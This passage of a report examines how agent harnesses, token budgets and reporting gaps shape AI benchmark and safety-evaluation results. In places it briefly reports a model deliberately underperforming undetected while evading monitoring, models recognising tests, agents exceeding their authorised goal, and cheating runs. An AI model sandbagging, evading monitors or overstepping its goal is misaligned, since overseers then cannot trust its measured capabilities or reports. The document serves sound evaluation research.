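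Their general rule is more useful than the three levels. Let *D*_claimed be the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to measure, and *D*_model the decisions that the harness leaves to the model. A score can support a claim about the model only if *D*_claimed ⊆ *D*_model, meaning that the model makes every decision being measured. If the harness makes some of them, the evaluator can either let the model make them instead or report the score as a result for the whole system. An L0 score, for example, would be good evidence for a customer who only wants clean trade data.

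This rule favours small common harnesses such as mini-SWE-agent, which leaves planning, searching and checking to the model. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that for strong models on machine-learning tasks, adding search trees, separate planners or several workers to a plain agent loop often helped little or lowered the score. It suggests that developers now train models inside plain loops like this, so the models have learned to do what the extra structure did. If so, a small harness does little to hold those models back, but it gives them an advantage over models without that training.

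### Separating the harness from the environment

Two evaluations can differ in the agent's environment as well as in how the harness runs the agent. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Their framework keeps the tasks and success criteria of seven benchmarks but replaces each benchmark's prompts, tool formats and loop with one common harness. They evaluated 15 models in more than 400,000 runs.

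For two benchmarks that involve web research, the researchers compared three scores: one from the benchmark's original set-up, one from the common harness with the live web, and one from the same harness with saved copies of the relevant pages. They used the change from the first to the second to measure the framework's effect, and the change from the second to the third to measure the environment's. BFCL tests tool use, and MultiAgentBench tests groups of cooperating agents.

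| Benchmark and model | Original | Common harness, live web | Common harness, saved pages | Framework change | Environment change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 | +2.0 | +34.5 |
| BFCL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 | +12.0 | +7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 | −54.5 | +7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 | −53.5 | +37.7 |

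Qwen's low original score on BFCL seems to be due much more to the live web than to the harness. Agents encountered missing pages, sites that blocked automated visitors, and search results so full of advertisements that they used up the token budget. On MultiAgentBench, replacing the original framework lowered both models' scores by more than 50 points.

The split is only approximate. The original scores are the benchmarks' published figures, so the web had probably changed before the new runs. The saved pages came from the benchmarks' official reference sources, and people had checked them, which made the evidence easier to find as well as more stable. Zhu, Li and colleagues warn against reading the environment changes as causal effects. There is also no result for the original harness with saved pages, so nobody can tell whether better pages would have helped it equally.

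*UniACE* also shows that a common harness can produce a strange ranking. On tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the original set-up. In the common harness, GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 55.7% to 28.7%. The records suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or put them in the wrong format. Both models ran under the same conditions, but the result probably reflects how well each suited this harness more than how well each would serve customers.

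### Running many agent harnesses in one evaluation harness

All three designs are easier to carry out if one evaluation harness can run any agent harness. Otherwise, a team needs a separate adapter for every pair of benchmark and agent. Harbor needs only one for each benchmark and one for each agent. It supported roughly 80 benchmarks and 22 agents in May 2026, which takes about 102 adapters instead of 1,760. Shi and colleagues check a benchmark adapter by running the same agent and model on the original benchmark and on Harbor's version, then comparing the scores.

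Harbor has separate settings for the agent harness and the model, so a user can change one and keep the other with a single edit. Harbor's *Agents* distinguishes external agents, which send commands to the container from outside, from installed agents, which run inside it. Most products, including Claude Code, run as installed agents, while Terminus-2 is external. A fault in the container can therefore stop Claude Code but leave Terminus-2 running, even with the same task and grader.

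Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, can also run products such as Claude Code and Codex inside a container. It intercepts the product's requests to its usual model and passes them to the model under test (*Agent Bridge*). Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* packages both products this way, so an evaluator can run Claude Code with any model that Inspect supports, and Inspect's time limits, token limits and logs still work.

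Inspect's default settings are better for comparing models than for testing a product such as Claude Code. They discard the temperature, reply length and reasoning effort the product requests, because its developer chose them for a different model. Claude Code normally sends some background work to a smaller model, but Inspect sends those calls to the model under test. Inspect also blocks web search run by the model's provider unless the evaluator allows it. To test Claude Code as customers use it, an evaluator has to restore its settings, the smaller model and web search.

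The defaults can also affect two products differently. An evaluator may give an agent extra tools that run outside the container, and Inspect normally executes them only when the model has requested that exact call. With most current GPT models, Codex has the model write a short program that calls the tools. The model has then requested only that the program be run, so Inspect blocks the tool calls inside it. Unless the evaluator changes this setting, Codex cannot use tools that work in Claude Code.

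## What does the choice of harness mean for safety tests?

Unlike a leaderboard, which compares agents in the set-ups their evaluators chose, a safety test of capability is meant to measure what a model could do for someone who worked hard to get results from it. A criminal group that wants help breaking into computer networks, for example, could write a better harness than the evaluator's. If the evaluator's harness is weak, the model will look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

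The choice of harness matters for safety tests because developers match their safeguards to the capabilities they measure. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' tests and safeguards, OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and says it adapted the safeguards to each model's capability profile. If a poor harness makes a model score too low, the model could get weaker safeguards than it needs.

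Other safety tests measure behaviour, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests or gives honest answers. In these tests, the evaluator wants to know what the model will do for ordinary users, so the relevant harness is the one they will use.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator can improve the prompt, add tools, manage the context better, or allow more tokens and attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the best score anyone could get from the same model. Nobody can observe that best score, because there is always another harness to try. Published gaps compare two set-ups that people have tried, so the true gap may be larger.

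Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness with a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor. The harness allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and deleted the oldest messages when the context filled up. The model solved about 33% of the tasks, about 29 percentage points below the best public result with the same model, which was 62.2%. They call the lower result low elicitation and the higher one high elicitation.

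If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, a model with these two scores would be well below that threshold in one harness and well above it in the other.

Better harness design doesn't explain all 29 points. The best public systems typically gave the model more tools or more computation, and often had prompts written for SWE-bench. A determined user could also spend more on computation, but prompts tailored to a benchmark might not help with that user's task.

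Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026, predicting 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, which is much higher than the low-elicitation forecast. It scored 80.9% in Anthropic's own set-up, about 4 points more. The forecast was based on a different harness, but mini-SWE-agent is at least as simple.

The gap hasn't closed everywhere. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the organisation ARC Prize, which reported in September 2026 that the model scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a new harness. Starace concluded from the GAIA experiment that the gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

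A small measured gap can also be misleading. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores. Tests of dangerous capabilities may often have the same problem, because fewer teams compete in public to improve the results.

### Why METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds

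In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR called its time horizons, which express a model's ability in hours of human work, "a reasonable lower bound" because it had put only limited effort into elicitation. It spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models used the same harness with at most minor changes. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, so a user could have spent several times as much and still saved money.

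Weak elicitation distorts a long-range forecast less than a judgement about today's model. Suppose that time horizons double every *T* months and that the harness makes every model's horizon too short by a factor of *k*. Models will then reach any given horizon *T* × log₂ *k* months earlier than forecast. With the doubling time of 218 days that METR used as an example, underestimating horizons by a factor of two makes the forecast about seven months too late. The same error could reverse a developer's decision about whether to release a model now.

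METR now selects a harness for each model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Using separate sets reduces the risk of choosing a harness that happens to suit the test tasks. METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, a limit that even a perfect harness wouldn't remove.

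In a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to decide whether models like it could soon become dangerous, using a measurement that might be too low. The estimated horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR checked several ways in which it could have underestimated the model:

- **Other harnesses.** In Codex, the estimated horizon was less than an hour. A simple harness that summarized old messages also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one. The task sets differed somewhat, so these comparisons are rough.
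- **Token budget.** METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then. The model gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first 5 million.
- **Faulty tasks.** Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- **Cheating.** METR counts a run as a failure if the agent clearly cheated. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes.

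An evaluator who had used only Codex, the developer's own product, would have reported a much shorter horizon. (With GPT-5, METR later found no significant difference between Codex and Triframe.)

METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. An outside evaluator can try other public harnesses, but it can't easily discover a better one that exists only inside the company.

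METR then extrapolated from past growth and took the 97.5th percentile as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too short for the two dangers it was assessing: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can sustain itself outside human control. With that much room, an underestimate of 30% or 40% would probably not have changed the conclusion, though it would matter a great deal for a model close to a threshold.

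The report also treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in the real world. Time horizons can still be called lower bounds on what agents can do on METR's tasks, because a better harness could raise their scores. Agents usually do worse on real work, most of which is less tidy than those tasks.

### How hard should an evaluator try?

A low score may just mean that the model ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using one ReAct harness and allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, allowed 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, where published evaluations typically allow about 1 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions,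 they allowed 5 million rather than the typical 64,000. They also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens.

Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, and larger budgets also helped on the cybersecurity tests. Gains on some other benchmarks were weaker. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so an evaluator who uses a small budget could miss some of the progress between generations. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, but the pattern also appears on other benchmarks.

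The harness let models submit an answer, revise it and submit again. In one of the two conditions, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Which condition is more realistic depends on the danger being tested. An intruder can see whether an attempt to break into a computer system has worked, but a person who needs expert advice may not know which of ten answers is right.

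When success is easy to recognise, pass@1 can greatly understate the risk. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@20 of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. Scores at large budgets indicate what a well-resourced group could achieve, and scores at small budgets indicate what people with little money could. Their own results are still lower bounds, because they deliberately used simple methods and did not tune the harness to each benchmark.

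The maximum settings don't always produce a model's best performance, so testers still have to search for the settings that do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max" effort. The company later corrected this to "high".

Evaluators may also need to try harnesses that are not yet in common use. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, describes an experimental harness that produced a 427-fold speedup on a task with a 100-fold threshold. But a harness can't guarantee that a model will perform as well as it can. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

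### A different gap in published research

The phrase "elicitation gap" also appears in research that doesn't measure the effect of a harness. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best model available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the broader mismatch between what papers test and what readers take them to show.

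Across 12,668 papers, the median paper's model was 10.45 index points behind the best one, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap would exist even if every paper had used the same excellent harness. (Starace cites an earlier version of the audit, with a median of 10.85 points and 4,766 papers. In the current version, 4,766 is the number of papers whose full text the researchers could analyse.)

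The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave the test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a score for the model, the median was 3.52. The typical paper did test an outdated or weaker model, but the gap may be smaller than the headline figure.

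The audit's findings on disclosure are more relevant to harnesses. Of the papers that tested a model capable of using tools, only 5.6% stated in the full text whether the model had access to them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A policymaker who reads that AI can't do a dangerous task may therefore be reading about an old model tested without tools.

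Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how weak choices could add up, with a SWE-bench Verified score that falls from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. Several steps also replace the model with an older or different one, so the drop is not an elicitation gap for one model. Six of the nine steps are estimates drawn from other comparisons.

### When the test is of behaviour

The strongest harness may be the wrong one for testing a model's behaviour. A bank about to offer its customers an assistant needs to know how the model behaves with the bank's own instructions and tools, because those customers aren't protected if the model is more honest only in a different harness.

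A model can behave differently depending on where people use it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The first result applies to people who use Anthropic's website, and the second is closer to what a developer gets before adding any instructions, so neither result alone describes the model's safety.

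Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured such differences in a large controlled experiment. Six models answered 2,617 test items in four set-ups, which produced 62,808 runs, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The items tested social bias, truthfulness, resistance to flattering the user's opinions (sycophancy), and whether models refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. The set-ups were:

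- a direct call to the model;
- a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad;
- a "multi-agent" harness, in which a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first could revise it once;
- a "map-reduce" harness, in which the model split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results.

The table shows the share of safe answers when the model is called directly, and the percentage-point change in each harness. Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy test.

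| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |

Across all models, ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered the score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that loss seems to come from a change in the question, because most items were multiple-choice and the calls that answered the separate parts rarely included the options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 items, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered none.

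A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. In multiple-choice form, 33.7% of answers resisted sycophancy, compared with 53.3% in open-ended form. Open-ended scores were also about 5 points higher for bias and 6 points higher for truthfulness. The format alone may not explain these differences, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones. Within each format, a harness that sent the complete question to three workers and combined their answers performed almost the same as direct calls. Both gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 in multiple-choice form, and in open-ended form the harness gave 837 and direct calls gave 843.

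Some individual effects were much larger than these averages, and they went in both directions. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Although the multi-agent harness kept the answer options, it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. Accuracy rose slightly on questions where it didn't. A small average effect is therefore a poor reason to skip testing the combination of model and harness that a company plans to release.

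The experiment also provides little evidence about agents with real power to act, because its ReAct loop had no access to email, files or the web, and only about a quarter of the loop's recorded runs used any tool. Gringras leaves open whether tests of deception or dangerous knowledge are equally sensitive to format.

For agents that do act, an evaluator has to decide whether to include the product's other protections in the test. OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised goal when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These figures compare the models' own tendencies, but they don't predict how often customers would see harm, because the released product also has monitoring.

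Copying the product's harness may not be enough if the model can tell it is in a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it doesn't say so. Both thezvi and Anthropic thought this had not yet distorted the results much.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

A model's name doesn't identify which version users will get. OpenAI's 2026 report *GPT-5.6 August Updates* separates the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna because Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July versions after the August release. A test of the August version of Sol therefore doesn't cover the version used in Codex.

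In September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the same model. The appendix also gives Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests, so a reader comparing two cards needs to check the test version as well. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the company was updating the "Codex harness" alongside the model. A behaviour test run in Codex before that update may not describe the product customers now use.

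Anthropic's comparison for Opus 5 specifies the product and whether there was a system prompt, which helps readers judge behaviour. For research tasks, Anthropic reported separate BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 of 83.73% with a single agent and 86.57% with several. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more informative about elicitation, because it describes the other harnesses METR tried, the token budget and how much each doubtful choice could change the estimate. Those details help readers judge whether a stronger set-up might have changed the conclusion.

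The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, including suitable scaffolding, tools and computation. They should at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, which suits tests of capability. They should also match the scaffolding and tools of the model's expected use, which suits tests of behaviour. Evaluators still have to estimate how much skill and money a misuser would have, and on some benchmarks a tenfold difference in the token budget is enough to change the result.

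## What must a report state, and who could set the standard?

A report of an agent's score should identify the model, agent harness, tasks, environment, grader and limits precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test, and it should include the cost. Most reports leave some of this out, and no official standard requires it. Researchers have proposed several reporting formats since 2025, but the main ones either omit details that affect scores or make them optional.

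### What benchmark papers leave out

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon on two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They read both reports and the benchmark's code but still couldn't decide which score to cite. One team had used the official agent loop, and the other had used its own. The official loop had since received a new version tag, so the version used for the first score was hard to recover.

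They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers. Eight present agent benchmarks, and four present static benchmarks, which consist of fixed questions and need no agent harness. They scored each paper on five fields, giving 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if it was disclosed.

| Field | What the paper should give | Mean, eight agent papers | Mean, four static papers |
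|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Agent harness and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, software or service that ran it, sampling, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
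| Overall | Average of the fields that apply | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers' scores ranged from 0.20, for the original SWE-bench and GAIA papers, to 0.70, for AgentBench, a collection of eight environments. None of the eight papers reported the tokens, money or time its runs used, though AgentBench came closest by giving an approximate number of model calls. None identified its environment by an image digest.

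The agent papers score lower because of their marks for benchmark identity, cost and failures. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that the harness field, which only the agent papers have, lowers the agent mean, but their own scores show that removing it would reduce that mean slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36.

A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass, and the marks are not entirely consistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state that the model always chose the most probable next token and made one attempt per task, and neither names the software that ran the open models. Yet SWE-bench received 0.5 for its inference settings and AgentBench received 1. Correcting either mark would affect that paper's score more than the agent mean, which would change by only about 0.01.

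A larger weakness is that the auditor scored the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers from their abstracts and code repositories because the web versions of the full texts failed to load. Some of their zeros may therefore be for details that the papers do contain. The audit also covers papers that introduced benchmarks, not the later reports in which developers announce their agents' scores. The SWE-bench paper appeared before most of the harnesses that people now use with it. The mean of 0.38 across these eight papers is a poor estimate for the field.

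Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers. Every zero was an omission, so they expect more from software that records the settings automatically than from stricter reviewers.

### Why a digest identifies an environment and a tag does not

A container image is a saved copy of everything installed in a container, such as the operating system, the programming language and the project's files. Evaluators usually download an image by its name and a tag, as in `osworld-env:latest`. The image's owner can move the tag to a different image at any time. Two teams could follow the same instructions a year apart and correctly report the same tag, but have tested their agents in different environments.

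A digest is a string of letters and digits that a standard formula, usually SHA-256, computes from the image's contents. Changing a single file changes the digest, so two teams that report the same digest used the same image.

Instructions for building an image are a weaker substitute. MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, publishes the command that builds its environment. But the result can vary between builds, for example when a software package has a new release. Such changes affected some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

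A digest identifies an image but does not preserve it. If the owner deletes the image, the digest can only show that a replacement is different. It also doesn't cover anything outside the image, such as live websites or the memory the host computer allows, so Anthropic's strictly limited containers and its unlimited ones could have had identical digests.

### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues want every agent benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, a form that describes the agent harness in seven layers. The table compares the card with the audit's fields. Its examples come from their card for *H*₃, the most elaborate harness in their experiment on SWE-bench Verified.

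| Layer | Minimum disclosure | Example | Closest item in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runtime, sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits, how the evaluation starts | Docker, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step | Environment image, stopping rule |
| Tools | Tool list, form of descriptions, how the harness selects tools and reports errors, hidden tools | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors | Tool list |
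| Context | Size limit, order, summaries, retrieval, memory, caching | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved steps | None |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation, return to earlier states | Three attempts with growing waits, up to three checkpoints back | Harness name and version, stopping rule |
| Observability | Logs, transcript format, checkpoints, whether others can audit failures | Full logs, ten saved checkpoints | Failure breakdown, in part |
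| Verification | Checks on the model's replies, self-checks, tests, final check of the patch | Self-checks, full validation, detection of anomalies | None |
| Governance | Permissions, forbidden actions, limits on side effects, secrets, human approval | A list of permitted tools | None |

The card covers how a harness manages text and handles errors in much more detail than the audit does. These details can be decisive, as the summaries in *MedicalHarness* were on browser tasks. Someone could fill in all the audit's fields for that harness without mentioning its summaries.

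But the card has no fields for the benchmark's version, the subset of tasks, the grader's version, the model's settings, the image digest, the date or the cost. Its minimum disclosures also omit the system prompt, so two harnesses with different instructions could have identical cards. An evaluator would need the audit's fields as well as the card's.

Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4's runs cost $34.19 in *H*₁, their minimal harness, and $22.19 in *H*₂, where the model scored 3.5 points higher. A reader who saw only the scores might assume the better result had cost more.

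Their example also shows how easily people leave gaps when filling in a form by hand. The card requires a list of tools, but the example gives only "task-relevant tools". A longer, 25-row specification, which they consider detailed enough to reproduce the experiment, doesn't list the tools either. Neither version states whether agents had network access. This omission is serious on SWE-bench Verified because an agent with internet access can look up the human-written fix.

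A card describes how a harness should behave, which may differ from what happens during a run. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose three measurements based on transcripts. The recovery rate is the chance that an agent is making progress again within *k* steps of a detected error. Context retention is the share of relevant files, tests and constraints that the model can see at each step. Control lag is the number of steps from when a problem is detected to when a correction reaches the model. They haven't calculated these measurements for their experiment, so nobody knows yet how well they explain differences in scores.

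Companies may object that their system prompts are trade secrets. The audit accepts a hash of the prompt instead, computed in the same way as an image digest. Matching hashes show that two runs used the same prompt, and an auditor who sees the prompt in confidence can verify that the evaluator used it. But a hash doesn't show what the instructions are, and adding one comma changes it as completely as rewriting the whole prompt, so hashes can't help a reader understand why two scores differ. If a harness inserts the current date, the hash also changes every day unless the evaluator computes it from the template.

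### Shared formats for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents a common format for evaluation results and a public repository for them. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, and began in February 2026. By May, the repository contained more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 formats, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

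Each result is a file that programs can read. In version 0.2.2 of the format, the file must identify the source of the result, the model, the evaluation framework and its version, the dataset, the metric and the score. The temperature and other details of how the model produced its answers are optional, as are an agent's tools, sandbox and limits. A file can therefore be valid if it identifies the evaluation harness but not the agent harness.

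Batzner and colleagues deliberately kept the requirements low so that the repository could include older results whose settings nobody had published. Stricter rules would have made the collection much smaller, but an accepted record may not contain enough information for a fair comparison. More than 98% of the results omit the service that ran the model or mark it as unknown.

That percentage mostly reflects one source, alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, which provided about 71% of the results. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, 27% of records included the service and 23% included the temperature. These figures are still low, but they suggest that sources vary widely in how much detail they provide.

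In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used this repository to build a public website that flags missing information. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The check relies mainly on the temperature, another sampling setting, the maximum reply length, the prompt template and the use of reasoning. None of these identifies an agent harness, so a record could pass without naming one. The figure may overstate how much evaluators withhold, because a setting in a paper's appendix counts as missing if nobody copied it into the repository.

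For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported results, so readers can't check those scores against another organization's. Among the groups of results that came from several organizations, 51.9% had scores that differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold.

Reuel and colleagues also compare their format, Evaluation Cards, with 15 earlier ones. They rate Audit Cards, EvalCards, Eval Factsheets and STREAM as partial frameworks for reporting evaluations, and find that none of the four defines a record for individual runs. Only Evaluation Cards have all six features in the comparison, though Reuel and colleagues chose the features themselves.

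Shared records are most useful when they include the individual answers. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM suite and compared each answer with the published one. They found two problems that the settings alone would not have revealed. For one benchmark, the same HELM recipe had selected different questions because the order of rows in the data had changed. For another, a model's published answers were empty, although the rerun produced text.

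Keeping such records need not take much work. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote small additions to two open-source agent programs, about 30 lines each, that save a file with the settings, token counts and costs after every run. Classifying failures is harder, because a person or another program has to decide whether an agent was stuck in a loop, used a tool wrongly or gave a wrong answer. Automatic checks can also miss implausible settings. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's validator would accept a temperature of 999 because it only tests whether the value is a number.

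Some frameworks already save most of what is needed. Every Eval Ever's converter for Inspect copies the prompt template, tools, limits, sandbox and retry settings from Inspect's logs. Automatic recording also helps with products that change several times a week, because a program can record the exact version at the start of every run, while a form filled in once per product would soon be out of date. Records in the repository stay fixed after acceptance. A correction becomes a new record that points to the old one, so earlier analyses remain reproducible.

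### A record for one benchmark

The next table combines the audit's fields with the relevant parts of the Harness Card and fills them in from Epoch AI's description of its SWE-bench Verified test.

| Item | Epoch AI's description | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI version 2.0.3, March 6, 2026 | Stated |
| Tasks | 484 of 500, one with an amended list of tests | Stated |
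| Grader | Unit tests on the changed code | Partial: no separate version |
| Agent harness | A simple loop with one action per turn and a reminder of the remaining tokens | Partial: no link to exact code |
| System prompt | Full text in the public logs | Stated |
| Tools | Bash, a text editor and a patch tool, with OpenAI's own shell and patch tools for its newer models | Stated |
| Token limits | 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones; the agent must submit after the turn that exceeds either | Stated |
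| Time and memory limits | | Missing |
| Network access | None | Stated |
| Environment | Linux containers built to SWE-bench 2.1.0 specifications, without later version history | Partial: no digests |
| Model version, provider, reasoning effort, sampling | | Missing |
| Attempts per task, date of run | | Missing |
| Cost | | Missing |
| Failures by cause | | Missing |

The description applies to every model that Epoch AI tests this way, which explains some of the gaps. The model version, reasoning effort and cost belong in the record of a particular run, and the public logs may contain them. The environment is the same for every model, so the general description could include its digests. SWE-bench uses a separate image for each task, so a complete record would link to a list of 484 digests.

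As the row for tools shows, newer OpenAI models get OpenAI's own shell and patch tools, which other models don't. A newer OpenAI model and a Claude model listed under the same harness name therefore don't have exactly the same tools.

Under the audit's rules, this description would score about 0.3, with full marks for benchmark identity, half marks for the harness and none for the other three fields. That is below the average for the eight agent papers, even though another team could build a fairly close copy of the harness from the description. The audit gives a breakdown of failures the same weight as the entire harness, so the scores for individual fields are more useful than their average.

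### A label short enough for a leaderboard

A leaderboard row can't fit all of this, but it can include the details that most often differ between tests with the same name. The row below uses Epoch AI's set-up with an invented model, score and date. The margin is one standard error for 484 tasks.

| Model | Score | Agent harness | Test | Limits | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M, dated version, high effort | 70.0% ± 2.1 | Epoch AI loop, bash and editing tools | SWE-bench Verified, 484/500, Epoch 2.0.3 | 2M new + 20M cached tokens, no network | One attempt, June 2026, link to record |

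If Epoch AI keeps a description of version 2.0.3 online, the version number in this label also identifies the prompt, the submission rules and the treatment of version history. An evaluator without numbered versions would need a much longer label or a link to the exact code. The link is important even with numbered versions, because the label omits the provider, the retry rule and the digests.

Hugging Face already supports a similar arrangement. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a score on a model's page with a link back to the full record, where readers can look up the settings.

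A full record does not make two results comparable. It can show that two tests used different harnesses, but not how much of the gap between the scores comes from that difference. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also point out that a badly designed experiment can get a perfect disclosure score.

Disclosure also does not prevent an evaluator from trying ten harnesses and reporting only the one that favours a particular model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. One remedy is to disclose the rejected attempts too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also recommends tuning the settings on one set of tasks and reporting results from another. These measures would make selective reporting easier to detect, provided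 the evaluator keeps honest records.

### What official bodies have published

The main official documents come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. None of these documents is binding on evaluators.

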